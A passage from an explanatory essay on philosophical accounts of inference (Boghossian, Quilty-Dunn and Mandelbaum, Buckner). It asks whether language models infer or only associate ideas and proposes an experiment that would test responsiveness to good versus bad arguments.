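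Experiments can't settle what an inference is. Gottlieb and colleagues describe three accounts. Paul Boghossian holds that a person who infers a conclusion from a premise must take the premise to support the conclusion. For Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum, it is enough that the mind has a built-in rule that responds to the form of language-like thoughts, whatever their subject. The rule can be bad, and errors in applying it can hide it. Cameron Buckner requires less. Some lions in a game reserve have learned that a giraffe is usually too dangerous to hunt but safe to attack when stuck in a sandy riverbed. In Buckner's view, a lion makes an inference when it recognizes such a situation by its similarity to earlier ones and attacks.

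The step from Dallas to Texas could easily count as an inference under Buckner's account. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's account would also require researchers to show that the network's representations have parts like those of a sentence and that a rule responds to those parts. Whether both are true is a hard factual question. Boghossian's account would first require researchers to agree on what it would mean for a network to take one thing as support for another. *Inference in (neuro)cognitive systems* (2025) uses a wider definition, in which an inference is a change from some representations to another that someone can judge as rational or not. This definition requires neither consciousness nor language, and it may include some artificial systems.

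Højer suggests avoiding the problem by replacing "reasoning" with "inference" in its statistical sense, drawing a generalization or prediction from data. This would remove some misleading associations, but it would not change what anyone expects a model to do.

Gottlieb and colleagues conclude that if language models think at all, they only associate one idea with another. Their test is whether reasons can change how a model moves from one thought to the next, or whether only non-rational means can. Gemini 3 Flash seemed to respond to a reason when it called a wrong subtraction a typo and corrected it, but it could have learned to associate such errors with corrections. A better experiment would give a model good and bad arguments for changing its answer, matched for length, confidence and familiarity. If models consistently changed their answers only for the good arguments, it would be hard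 to argue that they only associate ideas.
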